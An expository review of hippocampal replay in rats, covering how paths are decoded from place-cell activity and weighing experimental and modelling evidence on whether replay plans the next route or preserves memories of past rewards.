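# Hippocampal replay of paths to remembered goals as evidence of planning

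## How a path can be read from hippocampal activity

Hippocampal replay is a brief, ordered burst of firing in the hippocampus, a part of the mammalian brain that supports memory for places and events. It happens mostly while an animal rests or pauses. Many hippocampal neurons respond to particular places, and during replay they fire in the order an animal would reach those places along a route. A researcher who knows which place each neuron responds to can therefore read a path from the recording while the rat sits still. Some of these paths end where the rat has found food or water before. Neuroscientists disagree about the function of replay. It may help the rat plan its next route, preserve its memory of routes it knows, or update its estimate of what each choice is worth for later use.

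### Place cells

A path can be read from the activity of place cells, which are mostly pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the hippocampus, in the subregions CA1 and CA3. Each fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. Place fields stay in the same location from lap to lap, so the activity of a few dozen cells gives a good running estimate of the animal's position. Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018) explain in *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* that the fields rearrange in an unfamiliar enclosure, so cells with neighbouring fields in one room may have distant fields, or none, in another. An analyst can therefore hope to tell which of two rooms a firing sequence belongs to.

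These cells respond to more than place. On a narrow track, most of them fire more when the animal travels in one direction than in the other. In *Forward and reverse hippocampal place-cell sequences during ripples* (Diba and Buzsáki, 2007), rats ran back and forth for water, and only 267 of 1,256 neurons fired at 5 spikes a second or more in both directions. On the stem of a T-shaped maze, some cells fire differently depending on whether the rat will turn left or right. Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues (2026), in *The hippocampus as a generative model*, take these "splitter cells" as evidence that the hippocampus represents hidden features of a situation as well as visible location.

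### Theta sweeps, ripples and replay

While a rat walks, the electrical field in its hippocampus oscillates at 6 to 12 cycles a second, the theta rhythm. A place cell fires late in the theta cycle as the rat enters the cell's place field, and progressively earlier as the rat crosses it. Within each cycle, cells whose fields the rat is leaving therefore fire before cells whose fields it is entering. This produces a sequence lasting about 100 milliseconds, called a theta sweep, that starts a little behind the rat and ends a little ahead of it. In *Reversed theta sequences of hippocampal cell assemblies during backward travel* (2014), the experimenters carried rats backwards on a model train. The place fields stayed where they were, but the order of firing within each sweep reversed, so sweeps follow the direction in which the rat is moving rather than the direction it faces. Sweeps point forward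 on tracks and in T-mazes, and Nalluru and colleagues note that in open arenas they alternate between left and right. They usually occur during movement, but theta and its sweeps can continue while a rat hesitates at a junction.

When the rat stops to eat, groom or rest, theta generally fades and sharp-wave ripples appear. Each ripple is a slow deflection of the local electrical field with a fast oscillation on top, at roughly 150 to 250 cycles a second. It lasts about 40 to 120 milliseconds, and a large share of the place cells fire during it. Ripples also occur throughout slow-wave sleep.

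Replay is a time-compressed firing sequence that often accompanies ripples and decodes as a path, whether or not the animal ever took that path. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues give a typical duration of 100 to 300 milliseconds and a speed about 20 times that of the original run. Longer paths take longer to replay. *Hippocampal Replay of Extended Experience* (Davidson, Kloosterman and Wilson, 2009) reports that on a 10.3-metre track, replay moved at a median speed of about 8 metres a second, compared with the rats' running speed of about half a metre a second. In one case the decoded position travelled from the 8-metre mark to the 2-metre mark while the rat sat at 9 metres. At the median speed, such a path takes three quarters of a second, far longer than a single ripple, and long replays in this experiment continued across trains of several ripples.

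Ripples and replay are therefore distinct, and one can occur without the other. In *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, Widloski and Foster (2025) found replays without accompanying ripples in an open arena. Replay is also not always compressed 20-fold. Denovellis, Gillespie and colleagues (2021) report replay at the speed of actual movement in *Hippocampal replay of experience at real-world speeds*.

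### From spikes to a position

Decoding means estimating a variable, here the position, from neural activity. The usual reference for the method is Zhang, Ginzburg and colleagues (1998), *Interpreting neuronal population activity by reconstruction*. It starts from the rat's actual running. For every cell $i$ the analyst measures the average firing rate $f_i(x)$ at each position $x$. Then, for a short window of $\tau$ seconds in which cell $i$ fires $n_i$ spikes, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each position:

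$$P(x \mid \mathbf{n}) \;\propto\; P(x)\,\Big(\prod_i f_i(x)^{n_i}\Big)\,\exp\!\Big(-\tau \sum_i f_i(x)\Big)$$

$P(x)$ is the prior, the probability of each position before looking at the spikes. The rest of the formula is the likelihood of the spikes if the position were $x$. It assumes that each cell's spikes arrive at random around its average rate (a Poisson process) and that, at a given position, the cells fire independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the likelihood for one cell is $(\tau f_i(x))^{n_i} e^{-\tau f_i(x)} / n_i!$. Multiplying over cells and dropping the factors that do not depend on $x$ leaves the formula above. The analyst then rescales the results so that they sum to one over all positions.

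In a simple example, cell 1 fires at 20 spikes a second at place A and 2 at place B, and cell 2 does the reverse. In a 20-millisecond window, cell 1 fires once and cell 2 not at all. The rates sum to 22 at both places, so the exponential term ($e^{-0.44}$) is the same for each and cancels, leaving 20 for A and 2 for B. With equal priors, the probability of A is 20/22, or about 91%. If only cell 2 fires in the next window, again once, the probability of B is about 91%, and the decoded path runs from A to B over 40 milliseconds of activity.

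The estimate depends on both the cells' activity and the prior. A second spike from cell 1 in the same window raises the probability of A to 99%, while one spike from each cell makes the two places equally likely. If the electrodes had recorded only cell 1 and it had stayed silent, the probability of A would drop to 41%, because cell 1 fires more when the rat is at A. If the rat is sitting at B and the analyst allows for this by favouring B nine to one in the prior, the single spike from cell 1 yields only 53% for A. Replay studies therefore normally use a uniform prior, so that the rat's real position does not bias the estimate. The same formula and prior appear in work on other species, such as *Replay and representation dynamics in the hippocampus of freely flying bats*, and *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay* still uses the formula as the standard of comparison for a newer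 method.

Davidson and colleagues first tested their decoder on running rats, whose true position was known. With 500-millisecond windows, the median error was 7 to 9 centimetres. For replay, they had to shorten the windows to 20 milliseconds, which left far fewer spikes in each. Replay also has no true position to check the estimates against, so they checked whether successive estimates lined up. Because the decoder treats each window independently, smoothing by the method cannot explain a steady progression along the track. Such a progression can sometimes arise by chance, so researchers compare each candidate path with paths from scrambled data. The decoder also always assigns its probability to positions in its model, even if the cells' activity does not represent any of them.

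### Forward and reverse, local and remote

Because most place cells on a track prefer one direction, a decoder can estimate the direction of running along with the position. In forward replay, the cells fire in the same order as during a real run, and in reverse replay they fire in the opposite order. Davidson and colleagues show a reverse replay in which the decoded position moved from 7.5 metres down to 2.5 metres, although the active cells were those that normally fire when the rat runs up the track, a combination that no real run produces. Of the 263 replays that passed their tests, 40% were forward and 26% reverse; the remaining third showed no consistent direction.

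Replayed paths also differ in location. Local replay starts at or near the animal, while remote replay depicts some other part of the environment. On the long track, 40% of replays began within 50 centimetres of the rat, against 17% expected by chance, and about half began at least a metre away. An error in timing the start of an event could make a local path look remote, so the experimenters counted a path as remote only if it began elsewhere and ran towards the rat without passing it. A fifth of all replays still met that criterion. Forward and reverse paths were about equally likely to be remote. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues also describe replay of other enclosures, including some that the animal had last visited on an earlier day.

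### From sleep to waking

The first evidence came from sleeping rats. *Reactivation, Replay, and Preplay* describes a 1989 experiment in which Pavlides and Winson either let a rat run through a cell's place field or kept it out. Cells whose fields the rat had entered were more active in the sleep that followed. In 1994 Wilson and McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 cells at once and found that pairs that had fired together while a rat foraged also fired together in the sleep afterwards. The sleep before foraging showed no such match, so the experience had produced the pairing. Neither result concerned the order in which cells fired. Later work from the same group showed that the relative timing within pairs persisted into sleep, and in 2002 Lee and Wilson matched whole sequences in slow-wave sleep to runs along a track.

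It was natural to interpret replay during sleep as a memory process, because a sleeping rat is not about to go anywhere and theorists already supposed that the brain must re-run recent experience to store it.

In 2006 Foster and Wilson found replay in rats that were awake and had stopped to eat at the end of a track. The replay ran in reverse, from the food back along the path the rat had just taken, and on a new track it appeared after just one lap. A year later Diba and Buzsáki reported forward replay as well. Of 887 forward events, 841 (95%) came before a run, at the end of the track where the rat was about to start, and 395 of 464 reverse events (85%) came after one. They mainly discussed how this might affect associations in memory, but their closing sentence raised the possibility that the forward events help in "planning" the upcoming trajectory.

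The timing suggests planning, but a linear track is a poor place to test for it. A rat at one end can only run towards the other, and it has made the same run many times, so a forward sequence matches its future and its past equally well. Davidson and colleagues could partly separate the two because their rats often stopped in mid-track, where they could run either way. Of 27 local forward replays from such stops, 15 went the way the rat then went and 12 went the other way. That is close to an even split, but the sample is small, and with food at both ends neither direction was correct. Mazes and arenas with more routes gave stronger reasons to suspect planning. Gupta and colleagues reported replay of shortcuts that rats had never run, and Pfeiffer and Foster reported replay of paths across an open arena towards a remembered goal.

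### Planning, consolidation and goals

Planning can happen at decision time or in the background. Both kinds use a world model, an internal representation of which states exist and how actions lead from one to another. Planning at decision time uses the model to choose the next action, while background planning uses it to update values or policies (rules for what to do in each state) for later choices. For example, a thirsty rat might be at the junction of a T-maze with water in the left arm. It plans at decision time if it imagines running through both arms, compares them and turns left as a result. It planned in the background if it imagined running through the left arm an hour earlier, while resting, and this strengthened its tendency to turn left at the junction. It then doesn't need to plan when it gets there. *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making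 via the hippocampus* likens replay to SR-Dyna, a learning algorithm that revisits earlier states offline.

Consolidation is the strengthening and reorganisation of a memory after the experience. In its best-known form, systems consolidation, the memory comes to depend less on the hippocampus and more on the cortex. *Task Demands Predict a Dynamic Switch* notes that the discoverers of replay first proposed replay as the mechanism for this shift. Consolidation is easy to confuse with background planning, since both happen offline and leave lasting changes. But consolidation preserves what the rat already knew, such as the layout of the maze and the location of the water, whereas background planning changes what the rat will prefer to do, possibly based on a route it has never run.

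A path that ends at the water might express any of four things. It helps to consider how each would change once the rat is no longer thirsty.

- A reward memory is a record that water was in the left arm. Drinking does not erase it.
- The world model, which covers how the arms join and which turn leads where, also stays as it was. It contains no preference for any arm.
- A value is an estimate of how much reward to expect from a state or an action. If the rat has stored a high value for turning left, that value can remain high until new experience, or some offline update, brings it down.
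- A goal representation specifies the outcome the rat is now pursuing and helps to select actions towards it. Once the rat no longer wants water, this activity should go, or switch to something else.

Only the goal has to depend on what the rat wants at the moment. If a thirsty rat knows the maze, a decoded path to the water well fits all four.

The accounts make different predictions about such a path, mostly about when it occurs and what it affects. If replay is used to plan at decision time, the path should start near the rat, appear in the pause before it sets off, and change when the goal changes. It need not match the coming run, because a rat that weighs up two routes will replay one that it then rejects. But the replayed path should influence the choice, so altering it should change the next turn. If replay is used for background planning, the path can begin anywhere and can run backwards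 from the reward, which would update the value assigned to the places that lead to it. Such replay should be most common when something has changed, such as a well that has run dry, and it should affect later choices at the places it covered. Nalluru and colleagues lean towards this account, arguing that replay trains an internal model for future behaviour more than it determines the next move.

On the consolidation account, reward sites appear often in replay because rewarded experiences, like new and recent ones, are worth keeping. The replayed path may then be far from the rat or in another room, and the replay may occur during sleep. The path need not match the rat's next turn. Blocking replay should impair later memory but spare choices that rely on well-established memory. *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations* describes the contrast as one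 of timescale, between an influence on the current decision and a gradual effect that builds up over hours or longer.

One way to sort the events is by direction, with reverse replay for learning and forward replay for planning. *The content of hippocampal “replay”* still treats this division as useful, but Ólafsdóttir and colleagues consider it no longer clear-cut. They suggest that replay serves the task while the rat is engaged in it and consolidation once the rat disengages, even if it has not moved. If they are right, an average over every pause in a session will mix the two kinds of replay, and a weak match between replay and the next choice could mean either that replay never guides choices or that it does so only in some pauses.

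## The view that replay plans the coming route

An open arena tests planning more strictly than a linear track because the rat can head in any direction, so replay is much less likely to match its next run by chance. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded replay in such an arena, and their result is still the starting point for the view that replay plans the coming route.

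### Thirty-six wells and one home

The arena was 2 metres square, with 36 identical wells in the floor. The experimenters could silently fill any well with chocolate milk through tubes underneath, so the rat got no signal that a well was full. In the first half of each trial, the rat had to search for milk that was in a randomly chosen well. Once it had drunk there, the experimenters filled a fixed "home" well, and a rat that remembered where this well was could go straight back to it.

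The home well was in a new place each day. The random wells did not repeat during the first 19 trials of a day, so each of those trips home was a new combination of start and goal for that day. The rats took less time and shorter paths to reach home than to reach the random wells, although the shortest possible routes were equally long. They evidently remembered where home was and could not detect the milk from a distance.

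Pfeiffer and Foster recorded from four rats on two days each, with between 103 and 250 active CA1 neurons per session. They looked for bursts of firing while the rat was nearly still and decoded each burst in 20-millisecond windows. A burst counted as a "trajectory event" if the decoded position moved for at least ten steps of less than 20 centimetres each and finished at least 40 centimetres from its start. Between 25% and 44% of the bursts in each session qualified, giving 2,028 events that lasted about 104 milliseconds on average. The longest covered almost 2 metres. When the experimenters scrambled the cells' identities or shifted their place fields, fewer than 2% of the resulting versions of any event met the same criteria. Nearly all the events coincided with sharp-wave ripples, so they appear to be the two-dimensional version of the replay that others had found on tracks.

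### From an excess at home to a plan

Replay tends to start where the rat is, so events at the home well will represent home whatever their function. The argument therefore rests on events that occurred while the rat was somewhere else ("away-events"). These ended at home more often than at any of the other 35 wells, and home was a statistical outlier on both days (P < 0.001). When the home well moved on the second day, the excess of away-events ending at home moved with it, which a lasting feature of one spot, such as a nearby landmark, would not explain.

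The large amount of time rats spend at home did not explain the effect. It might make the place more familiar or give the decoder more data there, but wells where the rats had spent even more time showed no comparable excess. Pfeiffer and Foster found that an uneven spread of place fields, which could also pull decoded paths towards one region, did not explain the effect either.

The experimenters also tested whether replay simply returns to the place where the rat last found milk. They rotated and scaled the events that occurred at home so that the previous random well always fell at the same point, and did the same for away-events with the home well. The home well stood out strongly, but the previous random well hardly did, although the rat had just drunk there. This excludes the most recent reward as the cause. The result is weaker evidence against an effect of reward in general, because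 the home well had given milk on every trial and most random wells had given it once at most. Nalluru and colleagues compare the result with a later experiment in which replay favoured previously rewarded places and did not track the next choice.

The excess of replays ending at home doesn't show whether replay matches the path the rat takes next. To test this, Pfeiffer and Foster drew circles around the rat at 2-centimetre intervals, starting 15 centimetres out. On each circle, they measured the angle between the points where the replayed path and the rat's actual path crossed it. For away-events, the angles to the path the rat was about to take clustered around zero, while the angles to the path it had just taken were spread much more widely. So the events were not re-runs of the trip just made, though some of the difference could arise because replay at first avoids the path just taken,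 as *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay* (Mallory, Widloski and Foster, 2025) later reported.

During away-events, the rats showed no bias to face either the home well or their coming path, and the events fitted the coming path better than they fitted the rat's heading. This is evidence against the trivial explanation that rats face the way they are about to go and replay depicts whatever lies in front of them.

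The first 19 trials of each day test another explanation, that the hippocampus stores whole runs and plays one back. On each of those trials, the rat had not yet run that day from its current well to the home well, so it had no such run from that day to play back. The away-events still followed the coming path more closely than the past one, and home was still over-represented. The rats knew the terrain from many training sessions and may well have crossed most of the ground on each route before, but the combination was new. A process that could join familiar pieces into a new route would do what a planner with a world model does, whereas a store of complete runs could not produce that route.

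Finally, the rats sometimes left a random well and went somewhere other than home. Before these trips, the events represented home less strongly than before trips home (P = 0.0096), and they still matched the path that the rat went on to take. If replay favoured home simply because home left a strong trace in the hippocampus, it should have done so to the same degree before every trip. Of all the comparisons, this one fits best with a goal that changes from moment to moment, but it has by far the weakest statistics of those that link replay to the rat's next move. When the rat was at home and about to search for a random well, it had no known destination, and the events matched its coming path less closely. Pfeiffer and Foster suggest that a searching rat keeps changing its route as it goes.

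Together these controls make it hard to attribute the match to familiarity, recent reward, heading or a stored run. But the evidence is correlational, because the experimenters recorded replay events without altering them. A rat might decide to go home through activity elsewhere in its brain and then replay the route as a by-product of that decision, and every comparison above would come out the same. The very small P-values for the path comparisons (as low as 10⁻³⁰) also depend on treating each event as independent, although all the events came from four animals.

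Pfeiffer and Foster speculate that replay might guide the rat by linking the places along the route with estimates of value or with actions, and that place cells retrieve those links as the rat runs, perhaps with help from theta sweeps. (Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, found on another maze that theta sweeps can also point towards a remembered goal.) On this proposal, replay in the pause would change what the place cells retrieve when the rat reaches each place a few seconds later, rather than pick the next turn directly. That is planning for the coming route, but the mechanism looks a lot like background planning with a short delay.

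### Detours around moved barriers

An empty arena is a poor test of planning because the best way home is a straight line, which replay could follow without any information about which ways are open. If activity spreads between cells with neighbouring place fields, and the cells at the goal receive extra drive, the activity would run straight from the rat to the goal. The same process would send the replay through any barrier between them. For replay to go around the barrier, the hippocampus, or an area that drives it, must have learned how the places in that layout connect.

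Widloski and Foster (2022), in *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, ran this test. Their maze was 90 centimetres square with nine wells, and rats again alternated between a fixed home well and random ones. Before each session the experimenters put barriers into six of twelve slots in the floor, which allows 924 layouts. Both the layout and the home well changed every session, two or three times a day, and some rats went through more than 90 sessions. The barriers were rows of thin transparent rods that a rat could see and smell through, so a new layout changed where it could walk but little else.

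Three of the four rats yielded more than 100 place cells in every session, and the replay results come from their 37 sessions, 31 of which had barriers. The results reproduced the basic findings from the open arena. Replays that occurred while the rat drank at a random well ended at home more often than at other wells, and they lay closer to the rat's future path than to its past one. The rat was also more likely to visit home within the first five seconds of the next trial if one of these replays had ended there.

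To measure whether replay respected the barriers, Widloski and Foster cut each replay into short steps and scored every step by its direction. If $\theta$ is the angle between the step and a line pointing straight at the nearby barrier, the score is in effect

$$g\,(|\sin\theta| - |\cos\theta|)$$

where $g$ is a weight that is larger close to a barrier. A step that runs along the barrier scores $+g$, a step straight at it scores $-g$, and a step at 45 degrees scores zero. They averaged the scores over a session and then scored the same replays against each of the 923 layouts that were not in the maze. In 27 of the 31 sessions (87%), the real layout scored higher than 95% of the alternatives. By chance, one or two sessions would have done so.

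The fit to the new layout appeared early in each session. It extended about 18 centimetres from the barriers and did not depend on which way the rat was facing, so it is unlikely to have come from the rat just looking at them. If few cells have fields right beside a barrier, the decoder could lose the path there and make replays appear to stop short. A second analysis avoided this problem by measuring how long the decoded activity took to get from one location to another, whatever happened in between. The activity took longer to get between locations on opposite sides of a barrier than their distance would suggest. The six empty slots had no such effect.

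Meanwhile, the place fields mostly stayed in the same locations. Between neighbouring sessions, 58% of comparisons for individual cells and 87% of comparisons for individual locations met the criterion for stability. Decoding a replay with the place fields from a neighbouring session gave largely the same path, so the change was mainly in the order in which cells fired during replay. Some replays did cross barriers, which Widloski and Foster reproduced in a simulated network by mixing connections from an older layout into those for the current one.

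These results meet a requirement of the planning view. Planning only works if the paths considered avoid walls, and replay draws on a world model that is up to date within a session. But an accurate world model has other uses. The barrier score covers every replay in a session, including those that ended far from home, so it cannot distinguish a search for a route from a rehearsal of the layout. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* reproduces the detours in simulation from a representation of the layout, which the modellers updated whenever the barriers changed. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* treats replay in a similar home-and-away task as a way of building the map.

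### A network that learns when to pause

A replayed route can guide the animal's next move only if the brain turns it into a choice within a second or so. Most theories of learning from replay rely on changes in synaptic strength, and it is unclear whether these happen fast enough. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) propose a mechanism that does not need such changes.

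Their model is a recurrent neural network, a network whose internal state carries over from one step to the next. It stands for the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in decisions. At step $k$ the network receives an input $x_k$ (its position, the walls, its last action and reward, and the time) and updates its state $h_k$, which determines the probability of each action $a$:

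$$h_k = \phi_\theta(x_k, h_{k-1}), \qquad a_k \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid h_k)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the connection weights, which are fixed after training, so anything the network learns about a new maze must be held in $h_k$.

The task takes place on a four-by-four grid with walls and a hidden reward. The agent has to reach the reward as often as it can in a 20-second episode, and each time it does, it jumps to a random square. At every step it can move in one of four directions or "think", which means running a rollout, an imagined series of moves. The network samples each move from its own policy, and a learned world model predicts where the move would lead. The rollout ends when the imagined path reaches the goal or after eight moves. The network then receives the imagined moves as an extra input, together with a signal for whether they reached the goal. This input changes $h_k$, and with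 it the probabilities of the next action.

A real move takes 400 milliseconds of the episode and a rollout takes 120, so a rollout is worthwhile only if it shortens the way to the goal by more than 0.3 moves on average. Jensen and colleagues trained the network to collect as much reward as possible. Through this training, over 8 million episodes, it learned when to run rollouts and how to use the results, without programmed rules for either. After training, about 30% of its steps were rollouts.

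In the network, unlike in a rat, the modellers could test directly whether the rollouts mattered. When they forced the agent to do a fixed number of rollouts before it set off, it needed fewer moves to reach the goal as that number increased, up to at least 15. The improvement was much smaller when they set the feedback from the rollouts to zero, so most of the benefit came from the content of the imagined paths rather than the extra processing time. The agent also earned less reward when the modellers forbade rollouts, or kept their number the same but shuffled their timing.

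The most telling test measured how rollouts affected the agent's next action. For the same maze, square and internal state, Jensen and colleagues sampled rollouts until they had one that reached the goal and one that did not. The agent was more likely to take the first imagined move after the successful rollout and less likely to take it after the unsuccessful one. Since everything else was equal, the imagined path caused the difference.

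### How far the comparison with people and rats goes

The modellers gave the same kind of maze to 94 people online. They estimated how long each person thought before each move by subtracting the time the person needed to see and press a key, which they measured in episodes that displayed the best path. People thought longest before the first move of a trial and when the goal was far away, and the network did most of its rollouts in the same situations. Across individual moves, though, the correlation between a person's thinking time and the network's probability of starting a rollout was only 0.19. Thinking time correlated more strongly with distance to the goal alone, at 0.27. With distance taken into account, the correlation with the network fell to 0.07, which is above chance but corresponds to about half a percent of the variance. Nobody recorded brain activity in this experiment, so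 it provides evidence about when people deliberate but not about whether they use replay to do it.

Jensen and colleagues reanalysed the 37 barrier-maze sessions in rats. They kept only replays that started at the rat's position, and called a replay successful if it reached home without passing through a wall. Before trips home, the first step of a successful replay matched the rat's next step 62% of the time, compared with 40% for unsuccessful replays. Before trips to a random well, when the rat did not know where the milk would be, they found no significant difference.

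The network produces this pattern, but there is a simpler explanation. A successful replay by definition begins in a direction that leads home, and a rat that knows the way home will also tend to set off in such a direction. The replay and the rat's path would therefore agree more often than average even if replay had no influence on the rat. The trips to random wells don't distinguish between the two explanations, because under both, the agreement depends on knowledge that the rat lacks on those trips.

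Jensen and colleagues recognised this problem and looked for evidence that replay improves the policy while the rat stays put. If each replay refines the rat's policy and the next replay draws on the refined policy, later replays in the same pause should reach home more often. In pauses with at least three replays they did, after correction for the passage of time. The increase was significant from the first replay to the third (P = 0.009) but not from the first to the second (P = 0.068). Rats might also stop replaying once a replay has reached home, which would bias the comparison between early and late replays. Jensen and colleagues could rule out this bias in the network by drawing a second, unused rollout each time and scoring only that one, but they could not do the same in rats. They consider the bias less likely because the rats had to wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward anyway,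 and they add that stopping after a success would itself be a sign of planning.

The same wait also limits the comparison because the network is a theory of when thinking is worth the time it takes, and a replay during the wait barely delayed these rats. Unlike people, the rats did not pause for longer when home was further away. Jensen and colleagues also built in part of the resemblance between rollouts and replay by designing the rollouts to be paths that the agent could follow and to occur only while it stood still.

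The simulations show that brief imagined paths can improve the next choice without any change in connection weights, and that a network can learn when to use them. Whether a rat's prefrontal cortex uses replay in this way is an open question. The model predicts that prefrontal activity should shift towards the first action on a replayed path when the path turns out better than expected, and away from it when the path turns out worse. Testing this would require simultaneous recordings from the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex.

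## The view that replay preserves memories

In the open arena, the home well was both the rat's next destination and the place where it had found milk most often, so a replay that ended there could be a plan for the trip or a memory of a good place. The maze with changing barriers had the same problem, because it also had a single home well for the whole session. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to move the goal during the session, so that for a while the best-rewarded place is no longer the next destination. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021) did this in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, and their results are the best evidence for the view that replay preserves memories. Loren Frank, the senior author, recalls in the Simons Foundation's *Hippocampal Replay* that he had expected the experiment to support planning.

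### A goal that moves without warning

The maze was about a metre square and had a central box with eight arms. A trial began when the rat poked its nose into a "home" port in the box and got a little milk. One of two central ports then lit up at random, and the rat had to hold its nose there for 2 to 20 seconds until a tone sounded and a little more milk came. Then the ports in all eight arms lit up and the rat could visit one. Of these, only the port in the goal arm gave milk, three times as much as the ports in the box. Because the central port and the delay were unpredictable, the rat could not rely on a fixed series of movements and had to remember the goal. The pauses also gave it plenty of time for replay before it chose.

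The goal stayed in one arm until the rat had collected between 4 and 15 rewards there, depending on the session. The goal then moved to another arm without any signal, and the rat discovered the change when it found the old goal empty. In the "search phase" that followed, the rat generally tried a different arm on each trial until it found the new goal. In the "repeat phase", it kept going back to that arm. Each new goal was an arm that had not yet been the goal in that session, so the rat had nothing to gain from returning to an old goal until all eight arms had been used, which rarely happened.

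Gillespie and colleagues recorded from CA1 in four rats that had trained for about three weeks before surgery. Their decoder estimated position every 2 milliseconds from all the spikes the electrodes picked up, without first assigning them to individual cells. In about 95% of ripples, the decoded positions were spatially continuous. The experimenters called a ripple remote if most of the decoded probability fell in a different part of the maze (the box or one of the arms) from the rat. Depending on the rat, 35% to 47% of ripples were remote by this definition, which includes paths that start near the rat and continue down an arm. A simpler decoder with 20-millisecond windows gave the same main results.

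### What the rats replayed before choosing

Gillespie and colleagues first looked at search-phase trials on which the previous goal, the arm just visited and the arm about to be visited were all different. If replay were random across arms, each arm would account for 12.5% of the remote events before the choice. The previous goal accounted for about 20%, although the rat had not been there for at least one trial and was not about to go there. The upcoming arm appeared slightly more often than chance in two of the four rats. The arm just visited appeared far less often than chance.

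In a regression across all search trials, an arm's replay rate roughly doubled if it was the previous goal. This agrees with the estimate above, since one arm replayed at double the rate of seven others would get 22% of the events. Being the upcoming arm raised the rate a little in three of the four rats. But most remote events were still replays of arms that were not the previous goal, the last arm visited or the next one, and each of these arms was replayed at about the chance rate.

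Planning should be easiest to see in the repeat phase, because the rat then knows where the goal is, whereas a searching rat may have no route to plan. Yet the previous goal was still the most over-represented arm in replay during the repeat phase. The current goal was now usually both the last arm visited and the next, but its replay showed only a small effect that varied between rats. Replay of the current goal increased consistently only once the rat had collected at least five rewards there, and the number of rewards so far explained only 1% to 3% of the variance in replay from trial to trial.

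When the goal moved again, the rats' visits to the old arm returned to baseline within a few trials. Replay of that arm peaked several trials after the milk had stopped and stayed elevated for at least two more rounds of search and repeat.

Replay depended on how recently the rat had visited a place, as well as on reward. Among arms that had not been the goal during the session, those the rat had not visited for more than five trials appeared in replay more often than those it had visited in the last one or two. This is a problem for the simplest memory account, in which replay rehearses whatever has just happened. Gillespie and colleagues propose that every place has a baseline rate of replay, which goes up for reliably rewarded places and down for places just visited. On this view, replay maintains memories that might otherwise fade or get mixed up with others.

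### Replay and the next choice

Averages over many trials could hide a link between replay and choice on individual trials. But replay of the upcoming arm occurred less than once per trial on average, so the rats often chose an arm they had not replayed beforehand.

Errors in the repeat phase are a more direct test. If rats needed replay of the goal to find it, they should have replayed it less before going to the wrong arm. Three rats showed no consistent difference, and the fourth replayed the goal more before errors. The rats also did not replay the arm they were about to enter any less before errors, and two of them replayed it more. Remote replay in general was more common before errors, perhaps because the rats were uncertain or distracted. Gillespie and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell correct trials from errors by the number of times the rat had replayed each type of arm,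 but it performed at or near chance.

Replay of the old goal was no more or less likely before visits to it than before visits to any other arm. This is evidence against the idea that rats plan by replaying the old goal to remind themselves not to go back. The results did not change when the experimenters looked only at replays that ran outward along an arm, or only at the last replay before each choice.

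This is strong evidence that replay does not guide the next choice in this task, because the rats had long pauses in which to plan and the results held within individual animals. The evidence that replay preserves memories is less direct, because Gillespie and colleagues infer this function from the content of replay. The experiment did not test whether rats remembered an arm better after replaying it more, and the rats had little occasion to show that they remembered an old goal, since milk did not normally return to it within a session.

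The rats were also highly trained. They had received milk in every arm and knew the rules, and the experimenters chose this stage to study replay during reliable performance. Such a rat may be able to keep the current goal in mind without replaying the way there, while one still learning the maze may need replay to do so. *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning* reports that rats learning a new route replayed an efficient path before they began to use it. Gillespie and colleagues consider this compatible with their view. They argue that replay early in learning adds to what the animal knows about the task, and that other processes, possibly including theta sweeps, then use this knowledge to plan. If so, replay could match the next choice more closely during learning than after training without directing that choice.

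### The reward-history objection to the open-field result

Gillespie and colleagues offer a different explanation for the replays that Pfeiffer and Foster recorded. By their account, replay over-represented the home well because the well had given milk many times, just as replay in their own eight-arm maze came to over-represent the current goal after several rewards. They add that a bias against the path just taken, like the one in their maze, could explain why replay matched the future path better than the past one.

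One reply to this view is that replay represented home less strongly before trips to other places, even though the rat's history of reward at home was no worse at those times. Pfeiffer told the Simons Foundation that a rat was more likely to follow a replay that led elsewhere, even when it presumably wanted to go home. He acknowledged that the data could not show causality.

Frank replied that on these trips replay may have reactivated some earlier goal and perhaps biased the rat towards it. His working hypothesis is still that the replay itself updates a map and is not planning. But if a reactivated memory can bias the rat towards a place, then replay does affect its next move, and the dispute is partly about what to call planning. In the eight-arm maze, however, replaying the old goal did not make rats more likely to visit it. The difference before trips elsewhere is therefore still some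 evidence for planning, although its statistical support is modest.

### Replay of absent places and neglected paths

The memory view also draws on older evidence that rats replay places they can't reach at the time. Karlsson and Frank (2009), in *Awake replay of remote experiences in the hippocampus*, recorded from CA1 and CA3 in three rats on two W-shaped tracks separated by a high barrier. The rats ran on one track for three or six days before they were introduced to the other. From then on, they ran two 15-minute sessions a day on the new track and then one on the familiar track, resting in a box before and after each session.

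The experimenters tested every ripple in which at least five place cells from a given track fired, to see whether the decoded positions formed an orderly path along that track, as 5% would have done by chance. While the rats were on the familiar track, 182 of 442 such ripples (41%) replayed the new one. Replay of the familiar track was about as common, at 147 of 330 ripples (45%).

When the rats were on the new track, 79% of its replays ran away from the rat's position, compared with only 54% running away from the corresponding position when the rats were on the familiar track. This suggests that the remote replays were not simply local paths transferred to the other track. The rat's surroundings still had some influence on how a remote replay began, since the first cell to fire tended to be more active at the rat's actual location than the last cell. Karlsson and Frank suggest that local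 input may start a replay by activating a few cells, which then activate the rest of a stored sequence.

None of these replays could help the rat with its next turn, because they depicted the track on the other side of the barrier, though they might have been useful for its next session there. The new track was always both the more novel of the two and the one the rats had run on earlier that day, so the experiment can't show which of these features prompted its replay. If replay serves to store memories, the results also suggest that it does so during waking as well as sleep. In the rest box, 44% of candidate events replayed the new track when the rat had been still for no more than five seconds, compared with 36% when it had been still for longer.

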